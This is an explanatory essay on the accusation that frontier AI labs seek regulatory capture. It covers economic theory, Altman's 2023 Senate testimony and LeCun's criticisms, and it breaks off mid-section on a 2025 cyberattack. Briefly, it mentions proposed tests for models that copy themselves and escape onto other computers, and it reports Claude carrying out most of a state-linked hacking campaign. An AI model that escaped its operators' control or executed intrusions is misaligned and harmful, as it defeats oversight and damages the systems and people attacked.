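# The regulatory-capture accusation against frontier AI labs: its origins, its proponents and its force

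## What does it mean to accuse a company of regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence over government to obtain a policy that goes against the public interest. In AI, critics mostly accuse the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The accusation became common after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful AI systems, which would forbid training or releasing one without a government permit. Critics answered that the labs were warning of danger in order to win rules that would shut out their competitors. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor David Sacks have all made some version of this accusation.

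In the usual version of the accusation, the labs are incumbents, firms already established in a market, and the victims are entrants trying to join it. Some entrants are start-ups, and others develop open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor its users and cut them off, but a publisher of open weights cannot. A rule that made developers responsible for later misuse would therefore burden the publisher more. Economists use the term "entry barrier" for a cost or legal requirement that is harder for newcomers to meet than for incumbents.

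### Stigler's theory

Many people picture capture as slow corruption. A legislature creates an agency to protect the public from an industry, but the agency's officials work closely with the industry for years and eventually serve its interests. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that such a commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars in the 1950s relied on his letter when they described agencies in decline. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves little, because it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted the commission would come to favor the railroads.

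The Chicago economist George Stigler placed the problem earlier, when the regulation is created. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Others had already described industries controlling regulators, but they had mostly shown businesses bending an existing regulatory regime. Stigler added an economic explanation of how businesses could acquire a whole regime. On this view, nobody needs to corrupt the agency later, because it is already doing what the industry wanted it to do.

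Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm shares. An industry can seek four things from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms, whereas cash, though it looks the most attractive, draws in new firms that claim a share. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy, even though by his figures the quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year and half that sum in cash would have pleased the refiners equally. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. As an example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in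 1938.

Stigler drew partly on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why a democracy would tolerate regulatory capture. As ProMarket (2021) explains in a retrospective on the theory, a handful of producers, each with a great deal at stake, can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while millions of consumers who each lose a little have no reason to learn about the issue. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI and expects companies as large as Google and Facebook to shape the rules that legislators write to constrain them.

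Stigler's own evidence was thin. He mainly tested his theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. His most telling evidence came from Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that the broader pattern could have an innocent explanation, since states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads.

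He also admitted limits that his followers often omit, including that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Evidence against the stronger reading of his thesis soon emerged. From the late 1970s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and Congress had already imposed environmental rules that industry opposed. The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976, arguing that regulators balance the demands of industry against those of consumers and that no group gets everything it wants.

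### Bootleggers and Baptists

Public-spirited arguments for a rule have little role in Stigler's theory, but another economist, Bruce Yandle, included them in his. When Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review costly regulations, he expected industry to welcome his help, but he found that some company representatives feared he would get rid of the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offered an explanation based on the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut the legal competition for a day. Politicians could satisfy both groups with the same law while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons.

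Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, added that the two groups disagree about details. A bootlegger will back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Anyone looking for bootleggers should therefore read a rule's details, and Yandle named some things to look for: exemptions for existing plants, stricter standards for new ones, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of setting a target. His main example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors had lost the advantage of mining cleaner coal.

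The theory has become a popular way to describe the politics of AI safety, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known person to use it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, and even that people inside an industry may share their worries, but it holds that the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms. The concession about sincerity matters because a frontier lab might be both Baptist and bootlegger. Yandle saw something similar in the climate debates of the 1990s, where bootleggers presented themselves as Baptists. His theory gives reasons to expect such coalitions and to inspect the rules they produce, but it can't establish whether the safety advocates are right about the risks.

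### What counts as capture now

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Benefiting from a policy isn't enough to show that a company captured it. The definition also excludes bad laws that no company lobbied for and good laws that companies did lobby for. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold. They also warn against calling a policy captured while it is still being debated.

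Carpenter and Moss, both of Harvard, set the bar higher. They want a critic to do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for an opponent to refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

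Critics most often skip the last item and offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss reject this. They also reject inferring guilt from benefit, since almost any regulation moves money from someone to someone else and a search for winners will always find some. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the decision to the quiet influence of established stations that wanted no new rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion* that a closer look at the record revealed essentially no evidence of such influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, to keep costs down and reception clear.

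This standard will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think scholars and commentators currently diagnose capture far too readily.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the value lost to industry influence, are still enough to make it worth having, and strong if they aren't. Only strong capture justifies scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. When capture is weak, repeal would still leave the public worse off, so the sensible response is to repair the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

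An industry can also capture policy by loosening it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and Carpenter develops the idea in a study of the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies weaken a rule or its enforcement below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires, which saves them the cost of complying. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised, which removed the stricter rules without a vote on them. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably much more common today than capture that builds entry barriers, since most modern health, safety and environmental rules cost the regulated firms money they would rather not pay.

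Wei and colleagues, however, reviewed the literature on AI and found that most people who speak of capture mean only Stigler's kind, though the policy experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none. Under the broader definition, both sides can be accused of capture. A lab that lobbies for licences to keep rivals out fits it, and so does a company or investor that lobbies to defeat a safety bill that would have served the public.

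### A worked example

The entry-barrier version of the accusation rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a new safety rule cost every developer of AI models $20 million a year in testing, audits and paperwork, an incumbent with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. An entrant with revenue of $40 million would have to spend 50%, and would probably give up.

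Suppose also that without the rule the incumbent faces a 10% chance each year of losing $500 million in profit to an entrant, an expected loss of $50 million a year. If the rule eliminates that risk, the incumbent saves $50 million, pays $20 million and comes out $30 million ahead. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that burdens it, provided that the rule hurts others more.

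If the legislature exempts small firms, the entrant pays nothing and the risk returns to 10%. The incumbent still pays its $20 million but gets no protection, so it is $20 million a year worse off than with no rule. The incumbent breaks even if the rule cuts the risk by four percentage points, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. Whether it gains or loses depends on whom the rule covers and how much it deters them, so a reader who knows only that a big company supports "regulation" can't tell whether the company would gain.

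This example is simplified. Real compliance costs grow somewhat with a company's size, and an exempt firm may hesitate to grow past the threshold where the exemption ends. Most importantly, the example includes no figure for the harm that the rule prevents. If the tests avert a billion dollars of expected damage a year, the public may benefit from the rule even though the incumbent gains its $30 million, but if they avert none, the public only loses from weaker competition.

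Some rules serve a public purpose and also favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from Peltzman. Drug companies in the United States must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large firms can bear that expense far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs drove many smaller banks out of the market.

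### Three claims in one accusation

Someone who accuses a lab of regulatory capture usually makes three claims at once. The motive claim is that the lab backs a rule because the rule would hurt its competitors. The effect claim is that the rule would entrench incumbents, whatever anyone intends. The exaggeration claim is that the labs overstate AI's dangers to get the rule passed. Stigler encouraged people to treat motive and effect as one by telling researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its results. But any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, as the example of the invented incumbent can show.

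Suppose the company's executives support the safety rule because they want to keep entrants out, and they describe the danger accurately, but the legislature then adds the exemption for small firms. Their motive was as bad as the critics say, but their plan failed, and the company now loses $20 million a year under a rule it lobbied for.

Or imagine executives who are rightly afraid of the technology and give no thought to competitors. They support the rule without an exemption because they want every developer to run the tests. The entrant still closes, because the tests cost half its revenue. Here only the effect claim is true, and evidence that the executives are sincere doesn't rebut it.

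The exaggeration claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose executives inflate the danger because they want a single national rule instead of fifty different state ones, and the national rule exempts small firms. They have misled legislators, but they weren't trying to hurt rivals, and no entrant suffers. A lab that sincerely overestimates the danger may also talk a legislature into a needless rule, but the exaggeration claim would be false in that case, because it concerns what the lab says compared with what it believes.

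Each claim also needs different evidence. Evidence about motive includes internal documents and a record of which provisions a lab fought for when they would have cost it money. The claim about effect depends on the text of the rule, specifically whom it covers, what compliance costs and where the thresholds are set. To test for exaggeration, one would compare a lab's public warnings with its private assessments and with outsiders' findings. Critics with good evidence for one claim often write as though it proved the others, and defenders who have refuted one can write as though they had refuted them all.

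Even proving all three would not prove capture. The lab's lobbying would also have to have changed the policy in a way that went against the public interest. If the danger is real but smaller than the lab says, a rule that the lab promoted for selfish reasons and that hurts its rivals could still leave the public better off than no rule. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture and advise fixing the rule.

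## What did OpenAI ask the Senate for in May 2023, and who objected first?

On 16 May 2023, three witnesses told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee how they thought Congress should regulate AI. Sam Altman represented OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4, its most capable model, in March. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded AI companies but was better known for criticizing the technology's unreliability. Within days, critics wrote that Altman wanted the government to protect his company from competition. They mostly described his request as a demand for licenses, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) shows that his proposal was more qualified and changed as the senators questioned him.

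### What Altman proposed

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would test these models before release, have outsiders test them, and publish the results. A broad range of experts would help keep the safety standards up to date, and governments would look for ways to extend licensing around the world. The words "or registration" left room for a much milder rule, under which a company would only have to inform the government about a model rather than wait for a license. Altman didn't mention a new American agency in the written statement.

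Marcus was the first witness to propose an agency. During questioning, Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois asked which existing agency could deal with AI, and Marcus answered that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina later compared AI to nuclear power, where a federal commission licenses every plant, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need licenses too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this and would be enthusiastic about an agency. He also agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to take a license away.

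Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He wanted:

- a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license to enforce its safety standards;
- safety standards that included specific tests a model must pass before release, for example a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
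- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people. The journalist Will Oremus, on WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture if senators "just hand you the keys to the regulations". The definition Wei and colleagues use, however, requires a policy outcome, and in May 2023 Altman had only a proposal.

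Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law should define what it regulates. Altman first said he wanted to spare small companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest way to draw the line was by compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, but that regulators would have to move that threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, though he conceded that it would be harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents.

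These examples would set very different thresholds. Marcus had already told the senators about an unpublished study in which chatbots with opinions changed the views of the people using them. A licensing requirement triggered by persuasion alone might have covered many models in 2023, including some from small developers, while one triggered by the ability to create new pathogens would probably have covered very few. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and not for what models could do at the time. He hadn't settled on a definition, and the number of rivals his plan would have burdened depended on it.

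### Where Montgomery and Marcus differed

IBM wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under what Montgomery called "precision regulation", a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit or jobs would face strict ones. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said "I don't think so", and on licenses she said only "some of them potentially, yes". She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. Even so, IBM's proposal would have put duties on companies that used AI for sensitive decisions, while OpenAI's would have put them on the few companies training the most capable models, including OpenAI itself.

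Marcus supported both the agency and the license, but he wanted outsiders to have more control. Under his proposal, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, a developer would have to persuade independent scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people, and the agency could later recall it. He reminded the senators that OpenAI had once promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and was now, in his view, largely beholden to Microsoft, its main investor. He also complained that OpenAI had endorsed independent audits without, to his knowledge, submitting to any. Altman testified that OpenAI did use independent audits, and his written statement cites an outside group's preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously.

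Marcus and Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their models' training data. Altman's three points didn't include this, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret. Yandle advised people to look for bootleggers in the details of a rule, and an incumbent fits his description if it supports safeguards but leaves out the one that would expose its own secrets. But one omission from an improvised answer is weak evidence, and Altman had already welcomed a suggestion from the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, for something like "nutrition labels" on AI models.

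Some of the testimony also counted against a selfish motive. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough to pay for health insurance. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time. Marcus, who had criticized the company all morning, volunteered that anyone sitting next to Altman could tell his fears were sincere. But even a sincere chief executive can propose a rule that shuts out competitors, and several people in the room saw that risk.

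### How capture came up at the hearing

Senator Peter Welch of Vermont supported a new agency and asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might slow American companies down so much that China or another country overtook them, or it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

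Marcus, who spoke next, said "the other obvious peril is regulatory capture", in which the government appears to act while "we just keep out the little players". He added that he fully agreed with everything Altman had said. Altman had described the entry-barrier problem, without using the word "capture", before anyone at the hearing accused him of wanting it. But he had also told Welch that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, which he didn't specify, because even a small model could do great harm.

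Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected to the agency itself. He said that in his experience agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps. Blumenthal worried about enforcement, and told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" a new agency if Congress gave it too little money and scientific expertise. Hawley and Blumenthal were describing the slow decline of an agency, whereas the critics who wrote about the hearing afterwards mostly had Stigler's kind of capture in mind.

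Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman answered that only a small number would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw both benefits and dangers in this, one benefit being that the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. That is a reasonable point about supervision, but it also gave his critics an argument, because an agency that finds it easier to supervise a handful of companies has little reason to help more of them reach the frontier.

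### The proposal for superintelligence

On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman published a second proposal with fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, concerned AI systems that they thought might surpass human experts in most fields within ten years. They suggested that the leading developers coordinate their work, perhaps by agreeing to limit how much more capable the best models became each year. They also expected the world to need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

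The founders would have exempted companies and open-source projects from licenses and audits, which they called burdensome, as long as the models fell below a significant capability threshold. This exemption was clearer than the one Altman had offered Welch. It would also have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, because the founders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

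A suspicious reader could see an advantage for OpenAI, which would have built its lead without a license while later entrants would need one to reach the frontier. Yandle had noticed the same pattern in environmental rules that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones. The comparison isn't exact, because an existing power plant could operate under the old rules for decades, whereas OpenAI would have needed a license for its own next generation of models once they crossed the threshold.

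### Why the request looked suspicious

According to Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*, many analysts took the senators' friendliness towards Altman as a warning of regulatory capture. Durbin called the hearing historic because he couldn't remember large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Axios (2023) contrasted Altman's welcome with the combative questioning that technology executives usually face. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before. After the hearing, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*).

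Another explanation for the friendliness is that the senators already wanted rules for AI, and Altman was the rare executive who agreed. Several of them said at the hearing that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and that they didn't want to repeat the mistake.

Altman's request for regulation was less unusual than Durbin thought. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published the week after the hearing, points out that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had told some of the same senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight. Cryptocurrency companies had asked for regulation too. In Techdirt's view, companies that have grown large and fear newer competitors tend to welcome rules that small firms can't afford to follow.

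OpenAI seemed to fit that pattern because of a document that had leaked a few weeks earlier. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, had circulated it internally in early April, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis then published it under the title "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage over competitors. Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, open-source developers were overtaking them both, helped by Meta's leaked language model, LLaMA. Techdirt connected the memo to Altman's testimony and concluded that he probably wanted Congress to create the moat that OpenAI lacked in the market.

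The memo is relevant to the motive claim because it gives a reason for an incumbent to fear open-source competitors. But it is one Google engineer's opinion, and Sernau had no special knowledge of what OpenAI intended. OpenAI may even have been preparing to compete with open-source developers by releasing an open-source model of its own. On the day of the hearing, The AI Breakdown's *7 Takeaways from Today's Senate AI Hearing* relayed a news report that the company planned to release one. OpenAI's later lobbying in Brussels and later retreat from licensing are better evidence of its motives.

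The memo is also hard to reconcile with what Altman told Booker. If only a few companies could afford to train the best models, as Altman said, OpenAI already had a moat and a license would have added little to it. If open-source developers were catching up cheaply, as Sernau argued, a license would have protected OpenAI only if it applied to those developers, whom Altman said he wanted to spare. The two positions are easier to reconcile over a few years, because an open-source developer whose models kept improving would eventually reach a fixed capability threshold, lose Altman's exemption and need a license just as it became a serious competitor.

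### The first objections

The programmer and blogger Matt Rickard raised the possibility of regulatory capture three days after the hearing. In *On Regulating AI* (19 May 2023), he asked why Altman would want the government to regulate OpenAI and offered several hypotheses. One was genuine concern about an existential threat. Another was regulatory capture, which he called a playbook that almost every large technology company had tried, and he noted that barriers to entry might help OpenAI capitalize on its lead. The accusation had therefore appeared in its familiar words by 19 May, though Rickard only suggested it, and others may well have made it earlier about OpenAI or another lab. Critics had already voiced the same suspicion about other industries.

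An opinion piece from the same week, the Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation*, was much more certain. Its author expected new regulations to raise costs for entrants and protect OpenAI's profit margin. He or she also expected OpenAI to help write the laws, send former executives to staff the new agency, and later hire the officials who had written the rules. As an early sign of this, the piece claimed that Kennedy had asked Altman to head the agency, but Kennedy had only asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. It also argued that regulation reassures customers, since parents and schools are more likely to trust a product that the government oversees.

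The piece's most interesting argument was that Altman would gain contacts in government and favorable press even if regulation made OpenAI less innovative in the long run, or the plan backfired on the company. This weakens the defense that he owned no equity, because executives can gain more than money from lobbying. The argument is also hard to refute. Almost any chief executive who speaks to Congress gains contacts and attention, whatever position he takes, so these benefits don't show whether his request is selfish or sincere.

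On 20 May, Ayanian (2023) objected in *Congress Should Not Accommodate OpenAI's Regulatory Requests* that politicians had invited an industry leader to tell them how to regulate his own industry. By the following week the accusation had spread well beyond blogs and opinion columns. The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* placed Altman in a long history of incumbents who demanded regulation, and The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) ran in the 27 May print edition.

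Other critics focused less on Altman's motives than on the effects of his proposal. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, warned in a tweet that compulsory licenses for training would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Delangue had his own interest in the matter, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. Techdirt quoted him alongside a magazine article whose author thought a licensing agency was not a bad idea in itself but would secure OpenAI's lead, since the company had developed its own models without such oversight. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that an established company with billions of dollars behind it can easily recommend a licensing regime.

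Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, explained Altman's willingness to accept regulation with the theory of "raising rivals' costs", which Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in 1983. Instead of cutting its prices, an established firm can drive competitors away by making business more expensive for them, for instance by supporting a regulation like the $20 million safety rule described earlier.

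In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, the economist Joshua Gans added that licensing could help OpenAI even if start-ups continued to appear. He called licensing about as classic a restriction on entry as one can get, and noted that antitrust law offers no remedy when the government imposes the restriction. A successful start-up, he argued, could go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a license. The harder the process, the more attractive a sale becomes and the less the buyer has to pay. Start-ups would keep inventing things, but the incumbents would end up owning them. This argument doesn't require Altman to have planned anything, and it would apply to any start-up whose models crossed the threshold.

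More than a year later, in July 2024, Econlib published a fuller version of the accusation, *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* by Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro. They begin with OpenAI's change in 2019 from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits. Such a company, they argue, has an incentive to seek rents, meaning profits above what competition would allow, either by innovating or by persuading the government to keep competitors out. They don't object to OpenAI profiting from its early lead in research or its partnership with Apple, because they say both increase the total value the economy produces, whereas regulatory capture destroys value. The cost of training models already makes entry difficult, they write, and capture would make it "virtually impossible".

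Crombie and Nicastro also come close to the exaggeration claim. They complain that Altman hid behind vague warnings such as "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and that he should have stated any specific concerns plainly. But he had told Kennedy about models that copy themselves, and Ossoff about manipulation and biological agents. Their larger omission, shared by the Techdirt and Washington Examiner articles, is Altman's stated wish to spare small companies and open-source developers. Techdirt came nearest to discussing it, by quoting the complaint that nobody knew how the law would define a "powerful" model. The omission matters because the claim that licensing would entrench OpenAI depends on where the threshold falls, and these critics treated the proposal as though it had none. They could reasonably have called the exemption too vague to trust, or predicted that Congress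 would drop it.

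## What did Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng accuse the labs of?

In late October 2023, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in AI, accused large companies of scaring governments into restricting their competitors. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Ng had co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Sam Altman at Stanford.

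Both men were reacting to warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, known in the field as an existential risk. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a public statement comparing AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. By late October the British government was about to host a summit on AI safety, and Google DeepMind was advising it.

### LeCun's post of 29 October 2023

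LeCun had already warned that regulating AI research could lead to regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He was more specific in an argument on X with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. DailyAI reproduces their posts. Tegmark asked LeCun for arguments and thanked two European leaders for realizing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among those who had made that case.

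Tegmark seems to have meant lobbying by companies such as LeCun's own. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were supplying ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research and development.

News reports got some of this wrong. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei, but matching copies of the post in DailyAI and a forum thread called *Regulate Us!* both name Amodei. A CNBC report, carried as NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, gave the impression that LeCun had accused the three executives of running "fearmongering campaigns", but he had addressed those words to Tegmark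 and the scientists who agreed with him. LeCun cast these scientists as the Baptists in Yandle's terms, with the executives as the bootleggers.

He offered little evidence about the bootleggers, citing no bill or meeting in which any of the three had sought a ban on open models. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that he wanted to spare open-source developers below a certain threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI signed an open letter from Microsoft and more than 200 other companies, which Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, reads as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. OpenAI might have changed its mind since 2023, so the signature doesn't prove what Altman wanted then.

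### Why LeCun feared control by a few companies

LeCun told Tegmark that if the campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he called a catastrophe. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes his prediction that AI systems would become "the repository of all human knowledge and culture". People would then get most of their information through these systems, and whoever controlled them would control what people read and learned.

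He thought open models could prevent this, because people from many cultures could contribute to them, much as volunteers write Wikipedia. He argued that if governments regulated such models out of existence, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet", with serious consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else".

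The ranking depends on LeCun's low estimate of the danger from AI itself. In April 2023 he blamed the fear of AI on the "myth" of a hard take-off, the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone switches on a superintelligent system. He believed engineers could keep powerful systems under control by building in objectives and guardrails. Someone who thinks this will fail, or that criminals will remove the guardrails from a published model, could share his dislike of concentrated power and still want to restrict open models. Hinton mocked the case for openness by suggesting open-sourcing nuclear weapons too.

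On 1 November LeCun wrote that rules for deploying products were fine, and even necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He objected to regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Altman's licensing proposal was the kind of regulation LeCun objected to.

### Did he think the executives were lying?

Two days after the argument with Tegmark, LeCun joked that "at least one Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He then retreated, writing in a post quoted by VentureBeat, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used", although his joke had implied that other companies lied. He thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that they exaggerated the danger. He attributed this to a "superiority complex" that made them think they could be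 trusted with AI and the public couldn't.

LeCun clearly made the motive claim, since he told Hinton and Bengio that they were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research. He also made a strong form of the effect claim, saying that concentration would inevitably follow. He made only part of the exaggeration claim. He thought the executives overstated the danger, but if they believed their own warnings, they weren't overstating it to obtain a rule.

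The admission also weakens his claim about motive. An executive who sincerely fears powerful AI, and trusts only his own company with it, has a reason to restrict open models even if he gains nothing commercially. Arrogance would explain the lobbying that LeCun attributed to commercial self-interest. An executive could have both motives, but LeCun didn't explain how to tell them apart.

### Hassabis's reply

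On 31 October Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not trying to achieve regulatory capture. He named three kinds of AI risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, deliberate misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term difficulty of controlling systems as capable as humans. He wanted to start discussing regulation early so that governments wouldn't have to improvise "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

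Hassabis's reply answered LeCun's claims about motive and exaggeration, though he could offer only his word on motive. It didn't answer the claim about effect. Hassabis said misuse raised questions about the "proliferation" of AI systems and who had access to them. A government worried about proliferation might well restrict open models, and he didn't say how such rules would treat the people who publish them.

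Hassabis gave a more specific answer almost three years later. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he proposed a body whose rules would apply to all frontier-class models, open or closed. Its board would have a majority of independent experts and include representatives of open-source developers. The plan is much milder than the ban LeCun had warned of, and it would not cover small open models. But a developer that published a frontier model would face the same rules as Google, and might find them harder to follow because it couldn't control the model after release.

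### The cyberattack of November 2025

LeCun repeated the accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that it had stopped a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The attackers had used Anthropic's own model, Claude. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic called this "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". Hashim writes in *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* that, according to the company's figures, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work and four intrusions succeeded before Anthropic disrupted the campaign.

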